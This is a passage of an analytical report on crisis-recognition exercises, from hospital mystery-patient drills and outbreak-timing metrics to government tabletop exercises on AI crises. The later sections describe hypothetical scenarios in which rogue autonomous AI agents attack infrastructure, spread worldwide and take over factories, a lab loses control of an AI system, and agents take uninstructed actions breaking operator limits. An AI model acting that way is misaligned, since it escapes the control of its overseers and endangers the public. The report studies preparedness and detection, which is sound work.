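Pegasus involved thousands of people on three days, covering the emergence of the disease on 18 September, containment on 9 October and mitigation on 30 October. The organizers chose a new enterovirus from a fictional island, according to a government statement on Parallel Parliament (2025). Enteroviruses usually cause mild illness, but some can lead to meningitis or sudden paralysis. The organizers avoided rehearsing the last pandemic by choosing a virus that was neither influenza nor a coronavirus. The government argued that the lessons would apply to a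 range of diseases and routes of transmission. This is plausible for laboratories and social care, but less so for drugs.

Pegasus began at a much earlier stage of its pandemic than Cygnus did. But the government had announced the dates and the phase for each day in advance, in another statement (Parallel Parliament, 2025), so players who arrived on 18 September knew that a pandemic was about to emerge. They could practise judging how dangerous it was and when to act, but not whether the first odd reports meant anything.

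The government has published only early findings so far and has promised the full report for winter 2026. It planned a fourth phase, on recovery, for summer 2026. It used the early findings in UK government's *Pandemic preparedness strategy*, which replaced the 2011 influenza strategy in March 2026. UK government's *£1 billion invested in health protection as new Pandemic Strategy published* lists measures announced with the strategy that address the shortages of 2020, including larger stocks of testing chemicals and equipment and new services for large-scale testing and contact tracing. NHS England's *Pandemic preparedness & Exercise Pegasus* describes response plans organized by how a disease spreads, starting with diseases that spread through the air. Like the South Korean syndromes, these categories should still be useful if officials guess the next virus wrong.

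These stockpiles and plans help once somebody has raised the alarm. The organizers could have tested whether hospitals would raise it by sending a few of them a patient with a suspicious travel history on an ordinary day, without telling the staff on duty.

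## Unannounced test patients in New York emergency departments

New York City's health department sends actors into hospitals to see whether staff will notice a patient who may have a dangerous infection. The staff on duty don't know it is a test, so they have no more reason than usual to expect a crisis. *Assessment of Hospital Emergency Department Response to Potentially Infectious Diseases* (Foote, Styles and Quinn, 2017) describes 95 of these "mystery patient" drills. It appeared in the *Morbidity and Mortality Weekly Report*, the bulletin of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

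### How the drills worked

The department invited 50 hospitals in the city's 911 system, and 49 agreed. Each hospital received about two visits between December 2015 and May 2016. In 42 drills, the actor reported a fever, respiratory symptoms and a recent trip to the Middle East, which suggested MERS, the disease in Exercise Alice. In the other 53, the actor had a painted-on rash and reported a fever and a trip to Europe, which suggested measles. The actors gave these details when staff asked.

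An evaluator came in separately and timed each step. At most two employees per hospital knew about the drill. The hospital passed if staff gave the actor a mask and isolated them. It failed if nobody had assessed the actor within 30 minutes. The drill ended after a clinician's first evaluation, and the organizers then discussed it with everyone involved.

All the actors had suspicious signs, so the drills measured a hit rate but not a false-alarm rate. Staff still couldn't pass by raising the alarm every time, as players in an announced exercise can, because they didn't know which patient was the test and would soon have run out of rooms if they had isolated every feverish patient. They had to judge the actors by the standard they used for everyone else.

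### What the first drills found

Hospitals passed 74 of the 95 drills, or 78%. After an actor arrived, staff took a median of 1.5 minutes to mask them and 8.5 minutes to isolate them, but the slowest hospitals took 47 and 57 minutes. These times exclude actors whom staff never masked or isolated, so they make the hospitals look somewhat faster than they were.

Performance differed most by whether staff asked about travel. Hospitals passed 71 of the 81 drills in which staff asked (88%), but only 3 of the other 14 (21%). The question may not explain the whole gap, because careful staff may do everything better, and staff cannot question or isolate a patient they have not spoken to. But it probably explains much of it, because a MERS patient looks like someone with influenza if staff do not know about the trip. Some staff who learned of the trip to Europe were unsure whether it counted as a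 risk.

Foote and colleagues conclude that hospitals varied in their ability to identify these patients, and note that 19 of the 49 (39%) failed at least one drill. The pass rates alone don't support that conclusion. If every hospital had two drills and the same 78% chance of passing each, 39% (1 − 0.78²) would be expected to fail at least one. Two drills per hospital are enough to estimate how well a city does overall, but too few to identify its weak hospitals.

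### Later drills and a real patient

Ali and Williams (2019), in *No-Notice Mystery Patient Drills to Assess Emergency Preparedness for Infectious Diseases*, looked for improvement over time across 50 drills, run in three rounds at 41 community health centers in New York. Staff masked the actor at the first point of contact in 47% of drills in the first round and 75% in the last. But the last round had more actors with influenza symptoms, whom staff masked more readily than actors with a rash. That change alone would account for about 8 of the 28 percentage points. Among 13 clinic networks that took part more than once, neither speed nor quality improved significantly. The organizers preferred to visit a different clinic in the network each time, so this comparison mostly tested whether lessons spread between clinics.

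In the first half of 2026, the scenario changed to one in which staff should suspect bird flu. *Unannounced Drills Using Patient Actors to Evaluate Health Care Facility Readiness* (Kyaw, Foote et al., 2026) describes 73 drills in emergency departments, outpatient clinics and urgent care centers in New York, New Jersey and the US Virgin Islands. The actor played a patient with a cough, a fever and one pink eye who had not travelled. At least a day earlier, the patient had tried to rescue a sick duck in Central Park with bare hands, and the duck had died.

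Staff masked and isolated the actor in 60% of the drills, and in 55% of those in emergency departments.

| Emergency departments | MERS, 2015–16 | Measles, 2015–16 | Bird flu, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drills | 42 | 53 | 42 |
| Masked | 93% | 85% | 86% |
| Isolated | 83% | 77% | 57% |
| Both | 83% | 74% | 55% |
| Median minutes to mask | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Median minutes to isolation | 11 | 8 | 9.5 |

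Staff still asked about travel in 58 of the 73 drills, but at the first assessment they asked about contact with sick or dead animals in only 7. The travel question was a good one for MERS, but this patient had caught something in a park. Asking about contact with sick people would have been enough, because the actor was then to reply, "Does a sick bird count?" Staff asked about sick people at the first assessment in 14 drills. That question resembles the moderately general habits that Lussier and Shadrick wanted to teach Army officers, since it works for diseases that nobody has put on a list.

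The lower pass rate does not show that New York's hospitals got worse, because the 2026 drills covered a different set of volunteers and some took place while ordinary influenza was circulating. Staff masked actors about as often as before but isolated them less often, and 20 of the 42 actors in emergency departments ended up in a curtained cubicle or a hallway. Some departments may have had no free room. Isolation is also an imperfect sign of recognition. All 12 urgent care centers put the actor in a private room, perhaps because they see every patient in one, but four never offered a mask.

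Denver Health was slower to isolate a real measles patient than a mock patient in a drill the month before. McAlinn, Barton and colleagues (2026), in a short account of the hospital's measles preparedness, report that staff in the March 2025 drill masked the mock patient within six minutes and had the patient in an isolation room within nine. In April, an infant with measles spent 62 minutes in the waiting room. The hospital then had to trace 149 people who might have been infected, though none is known to have caught the disease.

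The hospital's electronic records raised an alert for patients with both a fever and a rash, and the mock patient had both. The infant had a rash, a cough and a recent trip abroad, but no fever when staff first took measurements, so no alert appeared. The hospital had tested its alert with the textbook case it was designed for. A second mock patient with only one of the two signs might have exposed the problem a month earlier.

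### What tabletop exercises measure

Most public-health exercises don't produce figures like these. *Designing and conducting tabletop exercises to assess public health preparedness* (2007) describes 31 tabletop exercises that Dausey, Buehler and Lurie ran with US health departments between 2003 and 2006, 16 of them about smallpox. The scenarios typically opened with one or a few suspicious cases that officials had to assess, so they gave more practice in recognition than Exercise Cygnus did, although the participants knew they had come to discuss an outbreak.

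The researchers judged the exercises from participants' evaluation forms, the facilitators' written reports and their own discussions. They used checklists in some exercises, but the format changed so much over the years that they could not count how many departments had each problem. They also never tested the same department twice. They called for measures that others could quantify and track over time.

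Their findings were still useful. Many departments had no quick way to reach doctors outside hospitals. In a few places, police officers learned during the exercise that they were responsible for transporting laboratory samples. Officials often delayed opening an emergency operations center while the imaginary outbreak grew, much as Traintown delayed its full alarm. Sending an actor into a waiting room would not have revealed these problems. However, Dausey and colleagues noticed that departments kept finding gaps that earlier exercises or real events had exposed but nobody had fixed.

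Later research also relies heavily on participants' opinions. Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues (2023) reviewed 29 papers in *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)*. They list questionnaires and rating scales among the most common evaluation methods, citing nine studies that used them. They found no evidence that exercises improve public health preparedness in the long term. The review is rather imprecise and contradicts itself about which type of exercise is most common, so it is more useful for learning how researchers measure exercises than how well exercises work.

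In a typical example, 52 staff from care homes and similar places in Toronto discussed an influenza outbreak online in 2022. *Influenza outbreak management tabletop exercise for congregate living settings* (Chan, Leis and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median rating of readiness rose from 4 to 5 out of 5 among the 30 who completed both questionnaires. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test what participants knew or whether they later did anything differently.

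Participants can sincerely misjudge their own progress. In the New York clinics, about 95% of those who rated the drills agreed that they were now better prepared, but Ali and Williams found little measurable improvement in the networks that had repeated the drills. If a company asks its managers whether a tabletop exercise on AI incidents was worthwhile, they will probably say yes, whether or not it improved their preparedness.

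Tabletop exercises can lead to changes that an outsider can check. *PanStop* (Moturi, Horton and colleagues, 2018) reports that a 2014 exercise at the World Health Organization's office in Manila exposed weaknesses in the office's plans for activating an emergency operations center. Staff improved the plans and tested them successfully the following year.

### Timing real outbreaks

Health officials can also measure recognition without an exercise, by calculating how long they took to notice real outbreaks. The usual standard is the 7-1-7 target, which Frieden and colleagues proposed in 2021. It gives officials seven days to detect a suspected outbreak after it emerges, one day to notify the public health authorities, and seven more days to complete the early response. *Implementation of 7-1-7 for improving timeliness in outbreak detection and response* illustrates the need for such a target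 with the West African Ebola epidemic that began in 2013. Health workers misdiagnosed the disease for months, and the epidemic killed more than 11,000 people. The World Health Organization has since included the target in its work programme.

Timing has to start before anyone has noticed the outbreak, so officials work out the start date afterward. According to *Evaluation of response to a cholera outbreak in January 2024*, a Ugandan case study, they use the day the first linked patient fell ill if the disease is not normally present, and the day cases rose above a preset level if it is always present. This solves part of the problem van Laere found in Swedish municipalities, where people could not agree on when a crisis had begun.

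Liberia assessed how quickly it handled 134 outbreaks and other health events between January 2024 and June 2025. *Adoption and use of the 7-1-7 timeliness metrics* reports a median detection time of 6 days, with a range of 0 to 69. Officials met the seven-day detection target in 97 of the 134 events. They left out four other outbreaks because laboratory confirmation had taken so long. Counting all four as misses would lower the success rate from 72% to 70%.

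Unlike a drill, the measure covers real events, including ones nobody thought to rehearse. But it covers only outbreaks that somebody eventually found, and it ignores false alarms, so officials who investigated every rumour would score very well. It also cannot separate the effect of training from that of better laboratories or telephones. A software company could calculate the same intervals for its AI incidents, from the first suspicious log entry until someone noticed it, and until someone with authority heard about it.

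### Why people miss rare things

Few emergency nurses have ever seen a case of MERS, and people are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues had volunteers search for targets in a simulated airport baggage screening task. The volunteers missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

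People also miss rare targets more often outside the laboratory. Radiologists missed 30% of a set of breast cancers in the clinic, but only 12% of the same cancers in a test where cancer was common. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of forbidden item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

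The main reason seems to be that people become more reluctant to say they have found something. Psychologists distinguish between how well a person can tell a target from a harmless item and how much evidence she wants before she says yes. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people wanted much more evidence, but they were not reliably worse at telling the difference. The average effect may be exaggerated, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects.

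The standard model defines the ability to tell the difference as

*d′* = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*),

where *h* and *f* are again the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, and *z* converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve. The team in the earlier example caught 80% of real crises and wrongly escalated 5% of harmless reports, which gives a *d′* of about 2.5. Suppose its members become stricter and escalate only 1% of harmless reports, with no change in ability. Their hit rate then falls to about 56%. They raise 40 fewer false alarms a year and miss one more of the five crises.

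Feedback can make this worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger effect in experiments in which people learned after every trial whether they had been right, probably because the feedback kept confirming that targets were rare. Admiral Bloch had months of such feedback in 1941, as repeated submarine reports came to nothing.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007) offer another explanation. They found that many misses happen because people who saw the target had got used to answering "no" quickly, and that these people catch the mistake if they can correct their last answer. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute misses to lapses of attention. These explanations suggest simpler remedies than training, such as letting a technician easily reopen a report she has just closed.

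### Whether practice with frequent targets helps

Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including slower responses and searching in pairs. Only one helped people find more of the rare targets, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. That remedy interrupted the search with a burst of trials in which targets were common and people learned immediately whether they were right. It also increased false alarms.

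In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 102 students who searched for a letter T among Ls. A burst of practice and practice trials scattered among the real ones both helped. False alarms stayed rare in both cases, perhaps because the task was so simple. In a later experiment, students found the letter they had practised most about 79% of the time it appeared, compared with 71% without practice.

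When 160 students had to look for both a T and an O, those who had practised on only one letter improved at finding that letter but not the other. Eye tracking in a further experiment suggested that this was because practice drew people's eyes towards shapes like the one they had practised on. Real threats may have more in common than a T and an O, which share almost nothing. In Wolfe's version, people practised on some pictures of guns and knives and improved at finding different ones.

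Many countries require similar tests at airports. Software adds a fake gun or bomb to the X-ray image of a real bag, then displays a message saying it was a test once the screener spots it. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that adopted the system, though much of the performance data is secret. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test images was no better than having two people read each scan.

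In the students' practice blocks, one trial in six or one in four was a practice trial, depending on the experiment. The New York drills are good for measuring recognition, but two actors in six months are far too few to change what emergency department staff expect to see, so staff probably learn mostly from the discussion afterwards. Short on-screen cases could give them practice much more often, as long as the cases varied enough.

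### Costs of testing people without warning

An unannounced drill takes up a nurse's time and possibly an isolation room that a sick person needs. New York's organizers limited this by stopping drills early. The NYC Health Department's exercise plan, *Mystery Patient Drill* (2016), allows no more than two hours.

They also kept the alarm from spreading. The NYC Health Department's *Mystery Patient Drill Overview and Checklist* advises hospitals to tell one more person about the drill, usually the infection-control specialist whom staff would call about a suspected case and who would decide whether to inform the health department. A software company could similarly tell its head of security before it plants a suspicious account for the night technician to find, so that she could stop the technician from cutting off a customer. But the drill would not show how she responds to a real call, which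 matters because the delays at Pearl Harbor came after the first report.

None of these studies measured whether staff resented the deception. The high ratings from the New York clinics are mildly reassuring, though staff may have been polite because their employer and the health department organized the drills. Staff may find drills harder to accept if managers use the results against individuals. Airport screeners who fall below a monthly standard must take remedial training, which is reasonable after hundreds of test images but would be unfair after a single encounter with an actor posing as a patient.

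Frequent tests can also teach people to suspect a test, and they may then explain away a real warning, as Lieutenant Tyler did when he guessed that the blip on the radar might be American planes. In a hospital, mistaking a real patient for an actor does little harm if staff mask and isolate the patient anyway. But a technician at a company who decides that a strange account is probably another drill may go back to her other work, so she needs a standing instruction to treat every case as real until told otherwise.

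## Government tabletop exercises on AI crises, 2024 to 2026

Governments have mostly prepared for AI crises by gathering officials and experts for a few hours and describing a crisis to them. This is more conventional than sending an actor into a waiting room, as New York's health department could do to test recognition. RAND, an American research organization that advises governments, has run many of these tabletop exercises and published detailed accounts of some. Players often struggled to work out what they were facing, even though they knew they had come to discuss an AI crisis.

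### RAND's "Day After" exercises

RAND first used its "Day After" method in studies of nuclear proliferation. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a later version, in which national security officials and people from the telecommunications industry worked through a fictional information war. The current series of exercises is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), often defined as AI that can do every intellectual task at least as well as a person, though researchers disagree about the term.

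An exercise lasts two hours, and the 10 to 16 players do not have to prepare. In many runs they play the senior members of the US National Security Council, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. In the first turn, an expert briefs them on a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future. They ask questions, discuss their options and recommend a course of action to the president. In the second turn, the expert tells them how the crisis has developed, usually for the worse, and they decide again. The facilitator then asks them to reconsider their first decisions. Some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

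In 2025 RAND's Rich Girven counted 52 runs of nine scenarios over the previous year, totaling more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players per two-hour run. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of runs. RAND could hold so many because busy officials will give up two hours more readily than two days. But each group sees only one crisis, whereas the captains at Fort Knox worked through seven situations and got feedback after each.

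The players always learn at the start that something serious has happened, though they may still have to judge what it is. In a scenario called Two Moonshots, China announces a $200 billion programme to build AGI within a year, and an American company says it has already built AGI and wants immediate help from Washington. None of the players knows whether the company's claim is true. According to Girven, the need for credible technical verification was a common theme across six runs.

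### An attack with no known attacker

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes four runs of the Robot Insurgency scenario, which RAND held over two months starting in spring 2025. Players heard that a huge cyberattack had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. It had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States, and intelligence reports described similar attacks around the world. The crisis was obvious, but the briefing did not identify the attacker.

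The players' choices depended heavily on whom they suspected.

| Suspected source | Response the players favored | Relationship with China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and deter or preempt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly before the agent spreads | Necessary partner |

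The United States could not easily mobilize against China and ask for its close cooperation in the same week, so a wrong guess about the source of an attack could do more harm than a slow response. In every run, some players wanted the government to get better at tracing AI-enabled attacks.

They also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defenses of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centers that might be compromised, and planning how to stop dangerous robots and vehicles. Leaders can start on such measures before they are sure who is responsible. The measures can still be disruptive, since isolating a data center also cuts off whoever depends on it. The players did not know which systems they could safely shut down, or whether the government could order a nationwide shutdown at all.

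Faster attribution would help less if the committee already thought a rogue AI agent was unlikely. Suppose that investigators name the right source 80% of the time and each of the two wrong ones 10% of the time. If the committee considered all three sources equally likely beforehand, and investigators then blamed a rogue agent, that explanation would be 80% likely. If the committee had given a rogue agent only a 10% chance and split the rest equally between China and terrorists, the same finding would raise it to just 47%. Despite this evidence, it would still be slightly more likely than not that China or terrorists were responsible. This is a reason to run scenarios, because people who have never considered a rogue agent will start with a probability far below 10%.

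Because the players were unsure whether more attacks would follow, they favored more aggressive responses and more preventive action, even if that action was disruptive. In Hawaii in 1941, by contrast, officers who were unsure asked for confirmation, and Washington told the Army to let Japan commit the first overt act. The players may have been more aggressive because 26 people had already died in Los Angeles in the scenario. The exercise format may also have contributed, since players who recommend shutting down a power network don't have to answer to people left without electricity.

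One group noticed that a rogue agent as widespread as the one in the scenario would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so officials could not rely on their usual ways of reaching each other. The same problem could hinder recognition. In the software company described earlier, the agent might control the messaging system the technician would use to report it.

The second turn began a week later in the story. The players learned that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, had spread through digital systems worldwide and were taking over factories. An expert identified the attacker for them, whether or not anyone had already worked it out. Smith and colleagues do not report how many players had suspected an AI agent in the first turn, or how confident they were. The name of the series, "Day After AGI", was also a strong hint that AI was responsible.

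RAND could make the first turn a test of judgement at little expense. Before the discussion, each player could write down a probability for each suspect. The organizers could then calculate a Brier score, a standard measure of such estimates:

*B* = Σ (*p* − *o*)²,

where *p* is the probability the player gave to a suspect and *o* is 1 for the real culprit and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. A player who wrote 50% for China, 20% for terrorists and 30% for a rogue agent would score 0.78 if the agent did it, worse than the 0.67 of someone who gave each suspect a third. But the culprit was the same in all four runs, so a player who always blames AI would get a perfect score of zero. To prevent this, RAND would have to write versions in which China, a criminal group or a faulty software update was responsible.

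The four runs are also weaker evidence of how a real committee would behave than the cast of roles suggests. Only 17 of the 50 players were current or former government officials, and the other 33 were analysts. In the third run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts. This mix is reasonable for collecting ideas from people with different backgrounds, but the training mostly reached people who will not sit on that committee.

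### Three European cabinets and FlowGPT

In a second set of exercises, officials had to decide whether there was a national crisis at all. RAND Europe held these exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France with the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and Mila (an AI research institute in Quebec). In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members over two turns. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) reports the results.

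The scenario involved FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model whose developer had the government's public backing and funding. Criminals were using it for large-scale cyberattacks. In the first turn, the cabinet could at least pressure the developer. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable open-weight model with few safeguards. Anyone could download it and run it on their own machines, so there was no longer a single company to pressure.

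Cyberattacks are routine, so the officials had to decide when their pace and scale amounted to a national crisis. They had no agreed triggers for this. Shamir and colleagues write that participants therefore "spent time debating what they were facing rather than responding to it". The participants knew the session was a crisis exercise, yet they could not readily agree that they were in a crisis.

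This resembles the fires in Traintown more than the attack in Los Angeles. Each cyberattack was only a little worse than the last, and someone was already responsible for handling it. The cabinets also had a political reason to hesitate. Acting against FlowGPT's developer would mean admitting that they had backed the wrong company or supervised it badly, and hurting a business they considered a national asset.

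The time the cabinets spent on the debate was not necessarily wasted. A cabinet that argues for twenty minutes and correctly decides that it faces a routine problem has done better than one that declares an emergency at once. To judge whether the debate was useful, the organizers would have needed to record how long each cabinet took and what it concluded. Three governments were working on the same problem, so the organizers could have compared their results. They could have used the method of Traintown's consultant, who asked managers to raise a hand when they wanted to take their first measures. If the French officials had raised their hands after the third piece of news and the Germans after the seventh, the participants would have had a specific difference to discuss.

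### Practice, thresholds or evidence

Shamir and colleagues conclude that governments should agree on escalation thresholds in advance. Researchers have since proposed several sets of criteria for AI incidents. A threshold would shorten debate about when to escalate, but someone would still have to choose its value.

Suppose a country normally suffers 20 serious cyberattacks a month, with some random variation, and ministers agree to treat 30 in one month as a national crisis. Chance alone would then produce a false alarm about once every four years. If criminals with a new AI model raised the average to 30 a month, the count would have only about an even chance of reaching the threshold in the first month. With a threshold of 25, that chance would be 84%, but the ministers would also get about two false alarms a year. (These figures assume that attacks are independent of each other. Real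 attacks come in waves, which would cause more false alarms.)

A threshold of this kind would also miss the most important news in the second turn, the release of a capable open-weight model. The release takes away the government's main means of control, but it is not an attack, so it would not add to the count. Officials would have to recognize what the release meant before the number of attacks rose. A written rule could cover such releases if its drafters had anticipated them, and the FlowGPT scenario is a good way to help them do so.

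The officials also lacked evidence. They could not evaluate the model independently, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them, which might have been biased. They did not know how exposed their own infrastructure was. More practice at recognizing warning signs would not have given them this evidence, just as it would not have given Britain more coronavirus tests in March 2020. A government laboratory that could examine FlowGPT might have determined within days how dangerous it was, but ministers would still have had to decide how much danger amounts to a crisis.

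Thresholds are most useful when the reason for delay is political. A minister who has publicly praised FlowGPT may find it easy to wait for one more report, no matter how good the evidence is or how many drills she has done. If the government had agreed on a threshold before it chose a national champion, she would have to explain why she was ignoring it. This is close to Richard Betts's point that leaders often have the warning and fail to act.

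The exercises provide little evidence that cabinet ministers need recognition drills. Ministers rarely see the first signs of a crisis, and these players worked from a prepared briefing. The analysts who would notice that several separate attacks had used the same model might need such practice, but the scenario did not include them. The case for thresholds is also weaker than it looks, because all three cabinets played without any. A written rule might have reduced the arguing, or the players might have argued about whether the rule applied. RAND could test this by giving half the groups a written rule.

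Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) describe another RAND exercise, run ten times with 119 participants. In its scenario, Viral Uplift, somebody accidentally releases a virus that AI helped to design, and a pandemic follows. The participants named better biological surveillance and early warning as the capability the country needed most. That capability requires instruments and laboratories, but the New York drills showed that nurses also have to ask the right question before anyone sends a sample to a laboratory.

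### Two exercises for a playbook

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran two AI exercises in 2024 for the narrower purpose of developing a playbook on how companies and governments should work together when an AI system is involved in a security incident. The first lasted four hours and took place in June at Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). CISA lists Amazon Web Services, IBM, Palantir and several AI security firms among the other participants. In the second, AI companies and critical infrastructure operators tested a draft of the playbook.

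CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the objectives as exploring how participants could share information, examining how companies respond to a "multistage AI incident", and finding weaknesses in their response plans. These objectives all assume that somebody has already identified an incident, and none concerns how quickly or accurately a company would identify one.

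An incident in several stages can still give players something to recognize. One company may see a strange login and another a model that gives odd answers, and each may mistake what it sees for a fault. The three hospitals in Exercise Alice had the same problem, because each saw one feverish traveller. Organizations connect such signs by sharing information, so CISA was working on part of recognition. But a company that sees only a harmless-looking fault has to decide that it is worth sharing, and players who have come to discuss an AI incident will decide that quickly.

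Clayton Romans, an associate director at CISA, told CyberScoop that part of the work was to establish a common vocabulary with companies that were new to the field. A shared vocabulary is necessary because a technician's phone call does little good if the person who answers does not understand what she is describing. American exercise doctrine requires clear procedures before anyone can hold a drill, so a playbook could be the first step towards drills in recognizing AI crises.

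CISA published the playbook in January 2025 as a voluntary guide to sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities. It has also posted the scenario from the first exercise, so other organizations can rehearse their response cheaply. But they could not use the same scenario to test whether players recognize a crisis, because any player who had read it would know what the first odd sign meant.

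Participants in the exercise told Axios that an attack on an AI-enabled system would require a different playbook from a typical hack. In *Thoughts*, the security blogger josephtlucas praised the exercise but suspected that AI was just another technique that existing procedures could absorb. He also considered "information sharing" too broad a problem to solve all at once. In his experience, security discussions focus on prevention, although defenders gain more from detection. He advised organizations to assume that an intruder is already inside and to notice, contain and recover from intrusions faster.

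His advice would give an exercise something to measure. Many security teams already record how long an intruder was in their systems before anyone noticed, and health officials track the same delay for outbreaks under the 7-1-7 target. CISA could have asked each company to bring that figure for its last few real incidents and to say whether detection would have taken longer if an AI system had been involved.

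By 2026 the American government was paying more attention to detection. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) contains ten voluntary practices for organizations that train or test highly capable AI agents. Two of them are to monitor for unexpected activity and to check that the monitors work and are secure. The agencies want organizations to look for a "control incident", which they define as an event in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the limits its operator set.

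The definition would help the night technician, since an account that nobody asked for is clearly an uninstructed action, but she would still have to judge whether it was significant. Forty short cases, some significant and some not, would complement the guidance well.

### Ambiguous intelligence about an AI laboratory

In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, ran an exercise that came closer to posing a recognition problem. The institute's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes the exercise, which took place alongside a symposium in Washington. Participants played American agencies, such as the CIA and the State Department, and foreign governments, including China's. They received ambiguous, incomplete intelligence that a leading AI laboratory might have lost control of an AI system, and they had to assess it and choose a response as the scenario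 continued.

In this exercise, the crisis was only a possibility at first. Players could reasonably have decided that the reports were wrong or that the laboratory had an ordinary software problem. Teams representing different agencies had different priorities and had to coordinate, so the exercise also covered convincing other people, which is part of recognizing a crisis.

But the intelligence opened a crisis simulation, and the participants had just heard a presentation about AI risks, including system failures. The story then escalated to include signs of foreign interference, vulnerable infrastructure and the possibility that China had developed AGI. A player who had dismissed the first report would have looked foolish, even though she might have been right given the evidence at the time. The frequent additions made the exercise better practice for adapting but probably worse practice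 for recognizing a crisis, because players who expect another twist have no reason to settle the first question.

The institute says the teams struggled with questions such as how to verify intelligence and how strongly to respond, but not what they decided about the laboratory. It concluded that current models of crisis response may not be equipped for the speed and ambiguity of AI-driven threats. This is plausible, but one workshop without a comparison cannot show it, because an equally ambiguous report about a biological laboratory might have caused the same difficulties.

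One participant, Peter Huang, said that there was "no plan, no manual" for any of these contingencies, and that it seemed impossible to write one that covered them all. He valued the workshop as a place to start thinking. His remark supports teaching officials skills that work without a manual, but it also supports using scenarios, because he reached his view by working through a particular one.

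### What the organizers were looking for

The exercises differ in how much they left open at the start, but none of the published accounts includes a measure of recognition.

| Exercise | When players learned of a crisis | What they still had to work out | Speed or accuracy of recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, Robot Insurgency, 2025 | At the start | Who or what was responsible | Not measured |
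| RAND Europe, FlowGPT, 2026 | At the start, as a series of cyberattacks | Whether the attacks amounted to a national crisis | Not measured |
| CISA, 2024 | At the start, judging by the objectives | How to respond and what to share | Not among the objectives |
| Institute for Security and Technology, 2025 | At the start, as a possibility | Whether the intelligence was right | Not reported |

The organizers ran these exercises to identify missing capabilities and plans, not to train detection. Girven describes RAND's goal as "not prediction but preparedness", meaning finding out which decisions, capabilities and plans a government might need. Smith and colleagues wanted to learn what players tried to make sense of, what they wished they had, and which playbooks needed writing. These goals did not require measuring how quickly players recognized a crisis or how often they raised false alarms.

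This is a good answer for exercises with senior officials. Somebody has already raised the alarm by the time the National Security Council meets, so it is realistic to start an exercise there. The exercises also found gaps in what governments knew. The players in Robot Insurgency did not know what robots and networked machines were in use in the country, which were most at risk, or how to shut down some without shutting down all. Outsiders can check whether a department has this information. Grierson's 1905 war game was valuable for the same reason, because the Admiralty could check its findings by counting its ships.

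Other findings follow from how the designers wrote the story. Players said they needed to identify the attacker after the organizers withheld the attacker's identity. The European cabinets had no thresholds, and setting them became a priority. These needs may be real, but the exercises could hardly have produced a different result. Players also had no budget to limit their requests. The groups in Robot Insurgency proposed seven capabilities and five playbooks, and a government that can afford only two of these learns little about which to choose.

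Girven also writes that, beyond searching for gaps, RAND is learning "how decision quality changes" as technology speeds up. But nobody scored the decisions in Robot Insurgency, and the team changed the scenario slightly between runs, which would have made scores hard to compare.

RAND's plans for later runs could fix part of this. Smith and colleagues suggest replaying the scenario with players who can trace the attack quickly, or with infrastructure that the government has already strengthened. If groups with fast attribution made the same choices as groups without it, the government could spend money on something other than faster attribution. RAND is one of the few groups in this field that has held enough exercises to make such a comparison.

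The organizers' reasoning also makes early recognition more important. Smith and colleagues doubt that the United States can deal with AGI mainly by making policy in advance, and expect policy to develop through crises and particular incidents. A government can learn from incidents only if someone notices them. The Day After exercises begin after someone has noticed the incident, and they don't include the night-shift technician who would notice it at the software company.

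AI companies have their own "day after" plans (Curi, 2026, *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*). In October 2026, Japan's finance minister said that the G7 countries intended to hold tabletop exercises on the risks of AI in finance, though they had not set a date (EconoTimes, 2026, *G7 Plans Tabletop Exercises on Artificial Intelligence Risks*). The G7 organizers could keep RAND's two-hour format but start the scenario a day earlier, with a few bank employees looking at payments that do not add up, and in some runs the cause should be a typing error.

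## Proposals for AI: warning signs, escalation thresholds and capability lists

The cabinets in RAND Europe's exercises had no agreed threshold for declaring a crisis, and AI developers have a similar problem. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear thresholds for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response, and found that companies' published safety frameworks differ on how to escalate risks. During 2026, researchers tried to provide more concrete guidance. One team listed warning signs and alert levels, another wrote a series of questions for deciding when to escalate an incident, and a third tried to work out which capabilities governments would need in many different AI crises.

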